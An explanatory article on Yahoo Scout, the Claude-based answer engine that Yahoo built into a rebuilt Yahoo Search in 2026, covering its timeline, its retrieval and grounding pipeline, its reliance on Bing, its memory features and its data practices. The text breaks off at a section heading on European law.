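# Yahoo Scout and the rebuilt Yahoo Search

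## What Yahoo announced and how it got there

On 10 November 2026, Yahoo took Yahoo Scout out of beta and made it part of a rebuilt Yahoo Search. Scout is an answer engine, a search service that replies with a written answer and sources instead of only a list of links. Yahoo had opened it to users in the United States on 27 January. Yahoo said in its press release, carried in Editor and Publisher's *After delivering more than 3 billion answers, Yahoo Scout exits beta* (2026), that Scout had produced more than 3 billion answers since launch.

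Yahoo announced a new search service, Pivot Search, which it described as "a ground-up rebuild of Yahoo Search" (Schwartz, 2026, *Yahoo Launches Pivot Search, Yahoo Scout App & More*). The name refers to users' ability to pivot between ordinary results and a Scout answer. Yahoo also released a phone app that combines the two, and gave Scout a memory of each user's past activity in it. The rebuilt search works in web browsers in the US, the UK, the rest of Europe and Switzerland, whereas the beta was available only to American users.

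Yahoo launched Scout on 27 January 2026 as a beta, a version that a company opens to users while it is still changing the product. It was available to all of Yahoo's nearly 250 million US users, on a dedicated website and inside the existing Yahoo Search app (Yahoo, 2026). The beta label mostly signalled that the product was unfinished, and Yahoo's chief executive, Jim Lanzone, called it "just V1" in a comment that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced at the time. On the same day, Yahoo also brought the technology to its other products through what it calls the Yahoo Scout Intelligence Platform, a set of AI features that includes email summaries in Yahoo Mail and stock analysis in Yahoo Finance with headlines that refresh every ten minutes.

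Yahoo says it spent the beta improving the quality and accuracy of answers, making them faster, and ensuring that each one has prominent links to its sources. It lists these gains without giving an error rate, response time or test method, so readers can't tell how large they were. Speed and links were already selling points at launch. In January, the trade publication Near Media reported in *Scout* that the launch version was fast, typically faster than Google's Gemini. It also liked the highlighted links, though it noticed that some of the sites named in an answer had no link. Axios' *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout* (2026) reported that every response already came with citations and source links, so Yahoo seems to have refined an existing feature during the beta.

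### Search engines and answer engines

A classic search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. Programs called crawlers fetch web pages, follow their links to other pages, and return periodically to pick up changes. The engine stores a searchable copy of the pages in an index, which lists the pages that contain each word, much like the index at the back of a book.

When someone searches for independent hotels in Barcelona, the engine looks up the words in the index rather than searching the live web. It collects the pages listed under those words, which may number many thousands, and scores each one on factors such as how closely its text matches the query, how many other sites link to it, how recent it is and which results earlier searchers clicked. It shows the highest scorers as a list of links, each with a title and a line or two of text. The user then has to open the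 pages, compare them and decide which to believe.

An answer engine takes over part of that reading, and a language model writes the answer. A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that writes one piece at a time, at each step picking a likely continuation of everything before it. Scout's main model is Claude, from the AI company Anthropic. Language models write fluently on almost any subject, but what they write can be false, and their training text stops at some date. A model that has only its training text has no information about this morning's share prices.

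The usual remedy is grounding, in which the service retrieves documents relevant to the question and gives the model both, so that the answer rests on those documents as well as on the model's training. *The 30-Year Head Start*, Yahoo's account of how it built Scout, uses the example "Why is Lucid Group stock moving today?" Scout collects live stock prices, facts about the company, related news and pages from the index of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, before the Anthropic model writes an answer. Without this retrieval, the model could easily give a plausible explanation of a different day's trading.

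Grounding reduces errors of this kind but does not eliminate them. A retrieved page may be wrong or out of date, and the model can misstate what an accurate page says. An answer engine still needs a search engine to crawl, index and rank the web pages it draws on. Weaknesses in the search engine can cause errors in the answer, for example when a spam site ranks well or a closed shop still has a web page.

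The biggest change for the user is that the software chooses among pages the user would otherwise have compared in a list of links, and merges them into an answer. The user can check that answer through its citations, which link to the pages that are supposed to support its statements. In practice, the line between services that list links and services that write answers is blurry, and Scout is close to it. Near Media called it "a genuine hybrid of AI and traditional search", partly because it often sent people to websites where another product would have tried to answer everything itself.

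### Yahoo's search before Scout

Yahoo advertises Scout as the product of more than 30 years in search. People have been looking things up on Yahoo since the mid-1990s, but for long periods other companies supplied the search engine, so the claim describes Yahoo's audience better than its technology.

Two Stanford graduate students, Jerry Yang and David Filo, started Yahoo as a directory of websites that human editors sorted by subject. The directory was meant to send visitors to other sites, but within a few years Yahoo was trying to be an all-purpose site that people would have no reason to leave. Liedtke (2026) traces the company's decline in search to that change in *Yahoo CEO Jim Lanzone on ‘the white whale of turnarounds’*. Yahoo paid so little attention to search that in 2000 it hired Google to provide it and promoted Google's brand on its own pages.

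The second handover has lasted much longer. In 2008 Yahoo rejected a takeover bid of about $45 billion from Microsoft, but it later outsourced its search business to Microsoft, a deal Near Media dates to 2009. When Scout launched, Search Engine Land reported that Bing still handled crawling and indexing, the first two steps in a classic search engine, for Yahoo's services.

Yahoo says it owns the software that works out what users are looking for and ranks content, as well as a knowledge graph, a database of people, companies, places and other things and the relations between them. It also has its own news, sports and finance material, and records of its users' searches and clicks. For Scout, it added two outside suppliers. Anthropic provides the main language model, and Microsoft provides Bing's grounding API, a paid service that feeds material from Bing's web index to other companies' AI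 products.

Liedtke reads the Anthropic licence as a "tacit admission" that Yahoo is behind. That seems right about the model, but for much of its life in search Yahoo has bought in the most expensive component and built a product around it. This approach spares Yahoo the cost of training its own model but makes it dependent on its suppliers. Yahoo can improve how Scout interprets a question or lays out an answer, while Microsoft largely determines the breadth and freshness of the open-web material Scout draws on.

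The telephone company Verizon bought Yahoo's online business for $4.5 billion in 2017 and tried to merge it with AOL, another early internet company, without much success. Apollo Global Management, a private equity firm, took over in September 2021 for $5 billion, which according to Near Media also covered AOL. Apollo then hired Lanzone as chief executive. He had run CBS's digital business and the dating app Tinder, and earlier was responsible for Ask 3D, a search page design that Near Media believes influenced Google.

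Before turning to search, Lanzone sold the publishers TechCrunch and Rivals, dropped some of Yahoo's advertising technology and closed AOL's dial-up service. He then overhauled email and fantasy sports. About a year before Scout appeared, the Near Media reviewer asked him whether Yahoo planned to do anything with AI and search, and got the impression that it did not.

Yahoo Research Group built Scout under Eric Feng, who had been the founding chief technology officer of the video service Hulu. Yahoo says the work went quickly because it already had parts such as Yahoo Finance's stock charts, and because AI tools let designers build working prototypes instead of static drawings. Staff on the US West Coast, in Britain and in the Middle East passed the code from one time zone to the next. Yahoo is praising its own staff here, so its account deserves some skepticism, but the point about existing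 parts is plausible because an answer about a share price needs a price feed and a chart no matter who writes the text.

Lanzone told Near Media that he saw Scout as a way to improve Yahoo Search and the company's other services, and not necessarily as an entry into the general competition over AI search. According to Liedtke, he also hopes it will become a flywheel that keeps sending people around those services. That hope is hard to reconcile with the November release, in which Yahoo talks of "pointing users back to the open web". Yahoo still faces the old choice between keeping visitors and sending them to other sites, and it now says it wants to do both.

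### From January to November 2026

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 January | Scout opens in beta in the United States |
| 11 March | Yahoo adds MyScout, a personalised homepage |
| 3 June | Yahoo puts Scout-based question tools into its sports and finance sites |
| 10 November | Scout leaves beta and becomes part of the rebuilt Yahoo Search |
| 12 November | Yahoo becomes the first company to license publishers' content through a new collective |

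In its January release, Yahoo said it would next add more personalisation, deeper features in particular subjects, and new kinds of search advertising. Its next two steps delivered the first two.

Yahoo (2026) introduced MyScout in its release of 11 March. MyScout gives logged-in users a page of tiles with their latest emails, the stocks they follow, their teams' scores and the day's news. They can rearrange the tiles and add new ones on almost any topic. Some tiles, such as stock watchlist prices, update in real time, and others update through the day. The page made Scout less like a question box and more like the all-purpose front page Yahoo ran in the 1990s. Yahoo still described Scout as in beta.

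In June, Yahoo put two AI tools on pages that people already used, rather than on Scout's own site. One of them, "Ask Kevin O'Connor", took questions about the NBA Draft, where professional basketball teams choose new players. Yahoo (2026) said in its 3 June release that the answers drew on the written coverage and show of O'Connor, its senior NBA analyst, and imitated his style. Axios' *Yahoo launches AI tools for NBA fans and investors* (2026) reported that Yahoo planned to withdraw the feature by the end of the month. The other tool, "Ask Yahoo Scout", appeared on selected stock pages and articles in Yahoo Finance and answered questions about companies and markets using the site's own news and data and the wider web.

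Both are grounded in a narrower set of documents chosen for one subject. Lanzone told Axios that they were the first products in "Scout as a service", his name for bringing the answer engine to every Yahoo property. Scout was still officially in beta, but investors could already be using it without having visited its website.

The November release applied the same approach to Yahoo's main search page. The Yahoo Search phone app had already let people switch between Scout and ordinary results since January, and the rebuild brought that choice to the website.

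The last entry in the table concerns the publishers whose pages Scout draws on. On 12 November, the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), a nonprofit led by publishers that collectively licenses their content to AI companies, opened. Guaglione (2026) reported the same day, in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, that Yahoo was its first licensee.

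## How Scout produces an answer

Yahoo gives "Why is Lucid Group stock moving today?" as an example of a question for Scout. The electric carmaker's share price can move because of a sales report, a new analyst rating, trouble at a rival or a fall in the whole market, so the right answer changes from day to day and may depend on several sources.

In its account, Yahoo names the main steps and suppliers but leaves out the searches themselves, the scoring rules and the instructions to the model. It describes its ranking system but doesn't say where ranking comes in the sequence, so the table below puts it in its usual position, between retrieval and writing.

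| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the question | The user's words | A subject (Lucid Group) and a purpose (the cause of today's price move) | Yahoo |
| Splitting it up | That interpretation | Several narrower searches | Yahoo |
| Retrieval | The searches | Prices, company facts, news and web pages | Yahoo and Microsoft |
| Ranking | Everything retrieved | A smaller selection | Yahoo and Microsoft |
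| Writing | The question and the selection | The text of the answer | Anthropic |
| Layout | The text, charts, tables, maps and images | The finished page | Yahoo |

### Turning the question into searches

Scout first works out what the user wants, using software Yahoo developed for its ordinary search engine. In the Lucid question, "moving" means a change in price, "today" means the current trading day, and "why" means the user wants a cause. A user who wanted only the price would need a number and perhaps a chart, but no explanation.

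Yahoo's knowledge graph helps Scout identify the company from its name. Yahoo says the graph has entries for more than 1 billion entities. An entry for Lucid Group could link to its stock symbol, LCID, and to its industry, managers and competitors. Those links would let the software find the right price feed and avoid confusing the carmaker with Lucid Diagnostics, a medical testing company that trades as LUCD. The number of entries is a poor guide to quality because it would be the same even if many were out of date.

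If the software picks the wrong Lucid at this step, Scout will produce a well-sourced answer about the wrong company even if every later step works properly. The user would probably notice that, but subtler misreadings are harder to catch. For example, someone might ask in the evening about a jump that happened after the market closed, and the answer might explain the regular trading day instead.

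Scout then turns the request into several specialised searches and sends them across Yahoo's network. Yahoo hasn't published the searches for its example, but a sensible set would cover the current price, recent company announcements, changes in analysts' ratings, news about other electric car makers and the overall market's direction. A single search for the user's exact words could easily miss a report headlined "Carmakers slide after tariff ruling", even if that ruling fully explained the price change.

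The set of searches may leave out one that the answer depends on. If Scout searches only for company news on a day when the whole market falls, the model will probably attribute Lucid's drop to whatever the company announced that week. Extra searches reduce this risk, but they cost money and return more irrelevant material for the next steps to remove.

### Retrieving and ranking the material

The searches return both structured data and prose. A data feed supplies a share price as a number with a timestamp, and a database can similarly supply a fact such as the location of Lucid's headquarters. News articles and web pages are prose, so software has to find the few sentences in them that are relevant to the question.

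Both kinds can be out of date, but prose is the bigger problem. An article from 10 a.m. may report that Lucid is up 4%, while the live feed at 2 p.m. shows it down 2%. Bing's stored copy of a web page may also lag behind the live page. In its announcement of Web IQ, a newer service that supplies Bing material to AI products, Microsoft warns that "no amount of modeling can compensate" for an index that is incomplete, stale or unreliable.

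Restricting the search to recent pages helps. One of Microsoft's Bing services for AI developers has settings for freshness and for the maximum number of results. But a search limited to the past day would miss a share sale announced last week, even if today's fall in the share price was a delayed reaction to it.

Ranking determines which retrieved material reaches the model. Microsoft's Web IQ does part of this work with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that each represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the software makes a list for the search and looks for passages whose lists are close to it. "Lucid lowers its production forecast" can then match a search about a falling share price, even though they share almost no words. Other models then rank the candidates.

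Yahoo also has its own ranking system, but hasn't said whether it uses embeddings. The company has extensive data on what people choose to read. It says the 18 trillion "consumer events" it counts across its services each year inform Scout, but doesn't explain how they affect an individual answer.

Ranking can choose weak sources, and popularity offers only limited protection because people often click on things that turn out to be wrong. On launch day, one user quoted by Search Engine Roundtable complained of spam sites among the sources and suspected Bing's index was responsible. Sources can also repeat the same information. If eight websites rewrite one agency report about Lucid, they may look like eight confirmations when there is only one.

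### What Bing's grounding service supplies

Yahoo calls its source of web material "Microsoft Bing's grounding API". An API is an interface through which one company's software requests data from another's. Microsoft has offered several products that fit this description, and the two companies do not appear to have published their contract. Microsoft's public documents therefore show only how such services generally work, and Yahoo's terms may differ.

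The best-known product, Grounding with Bing Search, costs $14 per 1,000 transactions, according to Microsoft's *Grounding with Bing*. Customers can use it only inside Microsoft's AI platforms, where a model calls Bing when it needs current information. They receive a summary written by a language model, with citations. Microsoft's *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* (2025) requires customers to display those citations exactly as supplied. Microsoft gives no warranty that the output is accurate or complete.

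Scout probably doesn't use this standard plan, which allows 1 million transactions a day. Three billion answers between 27 January and 10 November works out to an average of more than 10 million a day, so Yahoo would have exceeded the limit if even one answer in ten needed a Bing search. A ready-made summary would also fit badly with Yahoo's account, in which the Anthropic model writes from both Yahoo and Bing material.

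PPC Land, an online advertising trade publication, came to a similar view for a different reason. It reported that Microsoft closed its ordinary Bing Search APIs in August 2025 and directed customers to the grounding product, which cost 40% to 483% more. PPC Land interpreted Yahoo's partnership as different from the access other developers get, which suggests a separately negotiated deal.

Web IQ is closer to what Yahoo seems to need for Scout. Microsoft launched it in June 2026, months after Scout's debut, and Yahoo has not said that Scout uses it. For each search, Web IQ returns titles, web addresses, short excerpts, timestamps and source details, ready for the customer to feed into its own model. Microsoft says that, by its own measurement, 95% of requests take no more than 164 milliseconds, which suggests that fetching web material need not add much to the user's wait.

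Microsoft attaches detailed conditions to Web IQ. A customer that uses the results to ground a model must:

- credit each source near the text that relies on it, with a link back
- display no more than 200 characters from any single source, or fewer if the website's owner sets a lower limit
- keep the material out of any model's training
- delete the retrieved material once the request is complete, although it may keep the resulting summaries in a user's chat history for up to 30 days
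- tell Microsoft within 15 minutes which results it cited and which ones users acted on

The character limit helps explain why AI answers in general rely on paraphrase. A service under these terms can quote a sentence or two from a news report, but the model has to put the rest in its own words, and each paraphrase can change the meaning. The terms also forbid summaries that could substitute for the original, a rule that is much harder to apply than a character limit.

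### How grounding works

Scout then passes the selected material to the model. Yahoo hasn't published the format, but a typical grounded system assembles one long text. It begins with instructions to answer from the supplied sources, cite them and say when they don't contain the answer. The sources follow, each with a number, title, date and web address, and the user's question comes last. The model writes its answer as a continuation of this text.

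Grounding changes the text that the model continues. The model itself stays the same, because training has already fixed the numbers that determine which continuation is likely. Without sources, there could be dozens of plausible ways to explain Lucid's fall. If the input contains a report from that morning about a lower production forecast, a sentence about the forecast becomes far more likely than the alternatives.

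The effect lasts only as long as the request. Microsoft's definition of grounding covers temporary use of the material for a single query and user, and excludes training. Microsoft had already used nearly the same wording in its *Legal Terms for Bing Search APIs, with your LLM*, which covered customers who combined Bing results with their own model. If another person asks about Lucid an hour later, Scout has to retrieve material again and may find something different.

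Instructing the model to rely on the sources makes it more likely to do so but doesn't guarantee it, because what the model learned in training still influences every word it writes. Suppose a source reports that Lucid shares fell 6% after the company cut its forecast. The model might add that investors doubt Lucid can pay for its next car, which sounds reasonable and may once have been true. If no retrieved passage supports that claim, a reader can't tell from the prose.

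"Why" questions are especially prone to this. A price feed can prove that a stock fell, and a news report can prove that the company made an announcement, but neither proves that one caused the other. Financial reporters often write "after" to avoid claiming a cause, and a model summarising them can easily change it to "because". Sometimes the reporter was guessing too, so even if grounding makes Scout faithful to its sources, the user may still get a guess.

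More source material doesn't always help. In one of its own comparisons, Microsoft allowed ten results of up to 10,000 characters each, for a maximum of roughly 17,000 English words per request. Processing that much text takes time and computing power, and irrelevant passages can make it harder for the model to use the relevant ones. Microsoft's Web IQ therefore returns selected passages instead of whole documents. This saves money, but an excerpt can lose its context. If one paragraph reports a rumour about a takeover of Lucid and the next contains the company's denial, the model may receive only the rumour.

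### Adding citations, charts and tables

A citation needs a web address and a position in the answer. Some systems have the model insert source numbers as it writes, and others match finished sentences to sources. Yahoo hasn't said which method Scout uses.

Both methods can put a link in the wrong place. The model may attach the citation number for a stock report to a sentence that came from a company announcement. A link at the end of a paragraph may support only the last sentence, though readers will assume it covers the whole paragraph. Even a correctly placed link can stop matching the answer if the publisher later edits the page.

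Scout then arranges the text on the page with charts, tables, maps and images. For the Lucid question, readers can use the Yahoo Finance chart as an independent check on the text. For example, the model may have written "shares are up this morning" based on an article, while the chart, which uses live prices, shows a fall.

The layout depends on the question. When the reviewer at Search Engine Journal asked where to buy a Levi's trucker jacket in a colour called Midnight Harvest, Scout produced a short summary and a table of retailers with the lowest prices first. The answer had no product pictures. The reviewer didn't miss them and thought they might be absent because Scout lacked a product feed. A table like this is easy to scan, but it needs more care than a paragraph because a price in the wrong row misstates what a shop charges, and sorting by price can put an outdated low price at the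 top.

### The choice of Claude Haiku

In January, Yahoo named Claude as Scout's "primary foundational AI model" and gave speed, clarity, judgment and safety as its reasons. In a later account of the Lucid example, written after MyScout appeared in March, Yahoo identifies the model as Anthropic's Haiku and says it chose it for speed and for safety guardrails suited to Yahoo's scale. The two statements are compatible because Haiku is the small, fast line in the Claude family. Since Yahoo called Claude "primary", it may also use other models in supporting roles, but it hasn't named any.

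Smaller models are usually faster because they do less arithmetic for each piece of text they write. An answer of 300 pieces takes two seconds to write at 150 pieces a second and six seconds at 50. People used to ordinary search results will notice the extra four seconds. Less arithmetic also lowers the computing bill, which matters for a free service that produces millions of answers a day.

That speed comes with weaker reasoning. Yahoo hasn't said which version of Haiku Scout launched with, but the most likely candidate is Haiku 4.5, which came out about three months earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes it as a hybrid reasoning model, which means it can reply immediately or first work through a problem in writing. Working through the problem first tends to give better results on hard questions but takes longer. Yahoo hasn't said how often Scout does this, if at all.

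In *Claude Haiku 4.5*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the model 143 on an index that combines many tests, compared with 173 for the best model. Haiku 4.5 ranked 16th of 144 models when Anthropic released it and has since dropped to 109th of 240 as newer models overtook it.

The gap varies a lot by task. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles with unfamiliar rules, Haiku 4.5 scores 4% and the best model 95%. On ForecastBench, which tests predictions about future events, the scores are much closer, at 63.1 and 66.7.

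A small model is a reasonable choice for the Lucid question, because explaining a share price from a handful of supplied reports mostly takes careful reading, and a poor result on puzzles matters little there. It is less clearly the right choice for helping someone decide whether to refinance a mortgage, where sources disagree and the answer takes several steps of calculation. When Scout launched, Anthropic's head of product, Ami Vora, said that a service of Yahoo's size needs AI that can "reason, synthesize, and explain". Haiku can do all three to some degree, but Yahoo gave up some reasoning ability so that Scout could answer quickly.

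Yahoo does not appear to have said which model has run Scout since it left beta in November. Schwartz quotes the company on how the rebuilt search evaluates each query, with no mention of a model. Yahoo could have moved to a newer Haiku or begun sending difficult questions to a larger model, and users would see no label indicating the change. Tests of Scout from different months may therefore be tests of different models.

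### What Yahoo built and what it buys

In an interview for *Yahoo Scout looks like a more web-friendly take on AI search*, Lanzone said Yahoo licenses its language model because building one is very expensive and because Yahoo can serve its users better by adding grounding and personalisation data to other companies' models.

This is a sensible division of labour, partly because the model is fairly easy to replace. PPC Land reports that Yahoo Search used OpenAI's technology for AI answers and chat before Scout launched with Claude. Replacing the web index would be much harder, since Yahoo would have to find another supplier of Bing's size or go back to crawling the web itself.

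The division also determines which errors Yahoo can fix. If Scout confuses two companies called Lucid, Yahoo can correct its own software or its knowledge graph. If Bing supplies an old page, Yahoo can rank it lower but depends on Microsoft for a fresh copy. If Haiku's output includes a made-up cause for a price move, Yahoo can rewrite the instructions, add a checking step or pay for a stronger model, but Anthropic controls Claude's training.

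The Lucid example suits Scout because Yahoo Finance already has the prices, the chart and plenty of the news. Scout can draw much of the answer from Yahoo's own material and use it to check the rest. Yahoo would have far less to add to a question about finding a reliable plumber in Leeds, so the answer would depend much more on what Bing had indexed and how well the model interpreted it.

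## Where users meet Scout and what it remembers about them

Yahoo rebuilt its search page to handle both searches that need a list of results and questions that need a written answer. Someone looking for a plumber in Leeds may only need a few local firms with phone numbers and reviews, which an ordinary results page already provides. If the same person then wonders whether to repair the boiler or replace it, a list of links is a slow way to find out.

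### Switching between links and answers

Pivot Search evaluates each query and, if an AI answer seems useful, offers a Scout answer among the search suggestions. Users who choose it can switch between the answer and traditional results. Yahoo's examples of suitable queries, as quoted by Schwartz, are comparing two options and following step-by-step instructions.

Yahoo hasn't published its rules for sorting queries, but ordinary results suit some searches better than a written answer does. For example, a traveller who searches for "Delta check in" wants one page on the airline's website, and ordinary results will almost certainly list it first. A written answer could explain when check-in opens, but the traveller would still have to find the link and click it. On the App Store page for its phone app, Yahoo recommends traditional search for "simple navigation".

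The answer to "heat pump or gas boiler for a small terraced house" depends on insulation, energy prices, installation costs and any grants, so without Scout the user would have to compare several pages. Scout can put the two options side by side, probably in a table. Fast Company Middle East's *Yahoo claps back on AI search engines with Yahoo Scout* reports a strong bias toward comparative tables in a January demo. The user might then switch to links to find an installer or check the grant rules on a government website.

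Many queries fall somewhere in between. Someone who types "renew passport" may want the application form or a set of instructions, and the query doesn't indicate which. The software will sometimes guess wrong, but users can correct it with one extra click on the switch. What Yahoo offers first still matters because many people will accept it. Yahoo also says the configuration "changes with user's preference", which could mean a setting that people choose once or a page that adjusts to their past choices.

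In the headline of its November release, which Editor and Publisher carried, Yahoo said Scout was leaving beta "to underpin all of Yahoo Search". This is true in that users can now get a Scout answer from any search. The app also puts short AI summaries at the top of results, so some people will read AI text even when they came for links. But traditional results remain, and Yahoo promotes them as half of the product. Eric Feng, who runs the group that built Scout, said in the announcement that "search is about more than AI".

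Scout now reaches all of Yahoo Search. Yahoo says that Scout relies on the query and ranking software the company had already developed for ordinary search.

Outside the US, the new search page is open to users in the UK, Europe and Switzerland. Yahoo names the UK and Switzerland separately, so "Europe" probably means the European Union, perhaps with a few neighbouring countries.

### How Google combines links and answers

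Search Engine Land's *Yahoo debuts Scout, an AI search and companion experience* compared Scout in January with Google's AI Mode, a separate conversational interface where the user gets a full written answer and can ask follow-up questions. The summaries at the top of Yahoo's results are closer to Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the links for some queries, whether or not the user asked for one.

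The two companies therefore offer much the same formats, and their homepages became more alike too. On 25 November, Google changed the AI Mode button on its homepage so that repeated clicks switch the page between ordinary search and AI Mode, which opens a sidebar and shows suggested prompts. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*, wrote that the change reminded him of the design Yahoo had announced 15 days earlier.

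The resemblance isn't evidence that Google copied Yahoo. Google's homepage already had an AI Mode button, and the update changed what the button did. Both companies also have to fit two interfaces behind one search box, and a toggle is an obvious way to do that. Fifteen days would be a short time to design, test and release a change to such a heavily used page.

With Google's homepage toggle, people pick an interface before they type anything. Yahoo also has a homepage toggle, but adds a suggestion based on the query, which helps people who don't know in advance which format would suit their question.

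Google may be moving further toward AI. The Yeshiva World's *SEARCH SHAKEUP* (2026) reported that Google was testing a homepage for some users that replaced the "Google Search" button with AI tools below the search bar. Companies drop many such tests, so most people may never see this version.

### The app is Yahoo Search under a new name

The Yahoo Scout app, which Yahoo presented as part of its November launch, is the old Yahoo Search app with a new name and more features. The update notes on Yahoo's App Store page read, "The Yahoo Search app is now Yahoo Scout." The version number is 10.6.2, so people who already had the search app could get the new features through an ordinary update.

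Scout launched in January as a new site and, on phones, as part of the existing search app, though Axios' *Yahoo debuts personalized AI homepage MyScout* (2026) said in March that it had started as a standalone app and site.

The renamed app takes questions by voice, photo or text. Users can photograph a sweater to find out who makes it and where to buy it, or a foreign menu to get a translation. In voice mode, they choose a voice and talk with Scout. The app also has trending topics and news digests from Yahoo News. Users can switch between AI answers and traditional results with one tap.

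Voice makes answers harder to check. Yahoo's main argument for trusting Scout is that its links are prominent, but someone listening while cooking or walking can't easily look at them. Even if the links are on the screen, most listeners will have turned to something else by the time they pick up the phone.

The small print on the App Store page limits AI features to the United States. Together with the November announcement, this means a user in Leeds can get Scout answers in a browser but not in the app. The notice may be out of date, since Yahoo restricted Scout to American users throughout the beta.

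### Scout inside Yahoo's other services

Many people will use Scout without opening it, because Yahoo has built it into pages they visit for other reasons. The table gives one example from each of five services. Yahoo announced the Finance, News and Shopping features in January, and Yahoo (2026) introduced the Mail feature at a presentation to advertisers in March. The Sports example comes from the November launch.

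| Service | Feature | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Analysis by Yahoo Scout | A one-click summary of company news, analysts' ratings, financial results and earnings calls |
| Sports | Questions on the page | An answer about, for example, how a win affects the playoff race |
| Mail | Planner | Events, appointments and reminders from emails, collected with the user's calendar and tasks |
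| News | Comment Summaries | The main views in the readers' comments on selected articles |
| Shopping | Product research | A comparison of brands and products, with links to shops |

Scout can interpret a question more easily when someone asks it on a relevant page than in an empty search box. If someone on Lucid Group's page in Yahoo Finance asks "Why did it fall?", the page identifies the company, so Scout is much less likely to pick the medical testing firm with a similar name. Scout also suggests questions based on what the user is viewing. The suggestions save typing, but they will also influence what people ask. For example, a worried investor may click "What do analysts expect?" when it would be more useful to ask whether the company is running out of cash.

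Planner looks through a user's private emails for what Yahoo calls "life admin", such as a school event, and turns it into something the user can act on. Mistakes here have different consequences from those in a search answer. If Planner takes the wrong date from a school's email, the entry looks just like a correct one, and the parent may not reopen the email until after the event. Planner also shows dates from advertisers, starting with tax deadlines from the tax preparation company H&R Block.

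Comment Summaries condense discussions that often run to hundreds of comments. They can show what the commenters argued about, but people who comment on news articles are an unusual group, and readers could easily mistake a summary headed "readers say" for public opinion.

Yahoo says Scout in Shopping does in seconds research that typically takes shoppers hours. It draws on expert articles and user discussions and gives reasons for its top picks. Yahoo bought Vetted, an AI shopping company, in late 2025. Yahoo earns commission on some of the links, so shoppers have good reason to read the sources behind a recommendation.

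### MyScout

In March, Yahoo added MyScout, a homepage of tiles that combines several of these services. Users can make a tile from nearly any query, so they could keep a search for flights to Lisbon there as a topic to follow. Yahoo also offers tiles for horoscopes, games and product recommendations.

Yahoo put MyScout inside Scout for logged-in users. Axios reported that MyScout would also be an opt-in feature in Yahoo Search and would not have its own app. Feng told Axios that Yahoo wanted to let people get used to it before making it "more agentic", meaning it would do tasks for users as well as show them information.

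Yahoo calls MyScout the first personalised homepage for AI answers. The claim is narrow, since personalised homepages are much older than answer engines. This form of personalisation is easy to see, which matters more to users than whether it was first. If a tile follows the wrong team, they'll notice and can change it.

### What Scout Memories keeps

Yahoo introduced Scout Memories in November. According to Yahoo's announcement, Scout will remember details from a person's earlier activity in Scout and use them to tailor later answers. The App Store page lists preferences and past conversations among these details, with a favourite sports team and the stocks a person follows as examples.

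Yahoo hasn't published how Scout remembers users, but the method is probably an extension of grounding. A typical system stores short notes such as "vegetarian" or "follows Lucid Group", picks the ones that seem relevant to a new question, and adds them to the text that the language model receives. If someone who once told Scout that she was vegetarian asks for a quick dinner for six, the model would receive that note with her question and would probably suggest a lentil curry rather than a roast chicken.

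Scout's memory saves people from repeating themselves, but a remembered detail can be wrong or become outdated. Scout may treat a man as a runner because he researched running shoes for his daughter. Someone who asked about cheap hotels while unemployed may keep getting budget options after finding a job. In both cases the answer would look normal, and its citations could all be accurate, because citations support claims about a shoe or hotel without showing why Scout chose it.

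Because Scout uses memories, two people can also get different answers to the same question. This is intended when they ask for dinner ideas, but less welcome when they ask about a proposed tax or a vaccine, because they may assume that everyone sees the same summary.

Yahoo says users can view, delete or opt out of Memories at any time. "Opt out" suggests the feature is on by default. Viewing them is probably the most useful control, since it lets people correct a bad inference without losing the rest.

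Deleting a memory, such as "has diabetes," may not delete the conversation that produced it. When Search Engine Land tried Scout in January, past queries appeared in a list on the left of the page, so Yahoo was already keeping a history before it launched Memories. Yahoo's short description of the controls doesn't explain how memories and that history are connected.

### What Yahoo already knows about its users

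Memories start with what a person does in Scout, but Yahoo says Scout also draws on 500 million user profiles and the 18 trillion yearly events. The event count comes from Yahoo's internal data, and outsiders cannot check it.

Fast Company Middle East puts Yahoo's audience at 700 million people a month worldwide, which makes the event count about 70 per person per day. Few people make 70 searches a day on Yahoo, so the total must include very small actions, perhaps every page view and click. The article's only example of an event is a search for the score of a favourite team.

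Yahoo could use this information to find patterns across all users, for instance that most people who type a team's name on a Sunday want the score, or it could use each person's record to tailor their answers. Feng described something like the first use when he told Fast Company Middle East that each event makes "the overall totality of the experience smarter". In the same article, Jim Lanzone, Yahoo's chief executive, said personalisation was planned and that Yahoo already had the knowledge of its users to build it on.

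Yahoo is well placed to do the second because many of its users log in. Lanzone told Axios in June that logged-in users account for 75% of Yahoo's impressions, a measure of how often pages or ads are displayed. An account can link a person's question about mortgages to what they read in Yahoo Finance. But Yahoo's description of Memories mentions only activity in Scout. It gives no reason to assume that Scout reads a person's inbox before answering a question about holidays, unless that person has added Mail to MyScout or uses one of the Mail features.

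Yahoo also told Fast Company Middle East that it keeps user data internally and that the data does not train Claude or Bing. This addresses a common worry that a private question could later appear in somebody else's answer. Some version of the search words must still leave Yahoo, because Bing needs them to run the search, so the promise to keep data internally probably covers profiles and histories. Lanzone confused the matter in June when he told Axios that Scout is "trained on our information", but he most likely meant that Scout is grounded in Yahoo's articles and data.

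Advertising is a separate use, and Yahoo discusses it much more openly with advertisers. At the March presentation, Yahoo said Scout gives advertisers "richer, more actionable audience signals" from its search data. Its chief revenue officer, Rob Wilk, said the combination of mail, search and content shows consumer demand in close to real time. Yahoo describes the Memories opt-out as applying to tailored answers, so it may not stop Yahoo from using people's questions for advertising.

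The privacy label on the App Store page, which Apple requires developers to fill in themselves, gives a more formal list of the data the app may collect:

| Use | Types of data |
|---|---|
| Tracking across other companies' apps and websites | Location, contact information, identifiers, usage data |
| Linked to the user's identity | Purchases, location, contact information, search history, identifiers, usage data |
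| Not linked to identity | Identifiers, diagnostics |

Yahoo declares that it may keep a record of searches linked to a user's identity, but it does not list search history among the data it uses to track people across other companies' services. It lists location and usage data in both categories.

The label doesn't list photos or audio, even though the app accepts both. Apple doesn't count data as collected if the developer keeps it only long enough to respond to a request, so Yahoo may be deleting them right away. Or Yahoo may have added the features without updating the label.

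### What European law requires

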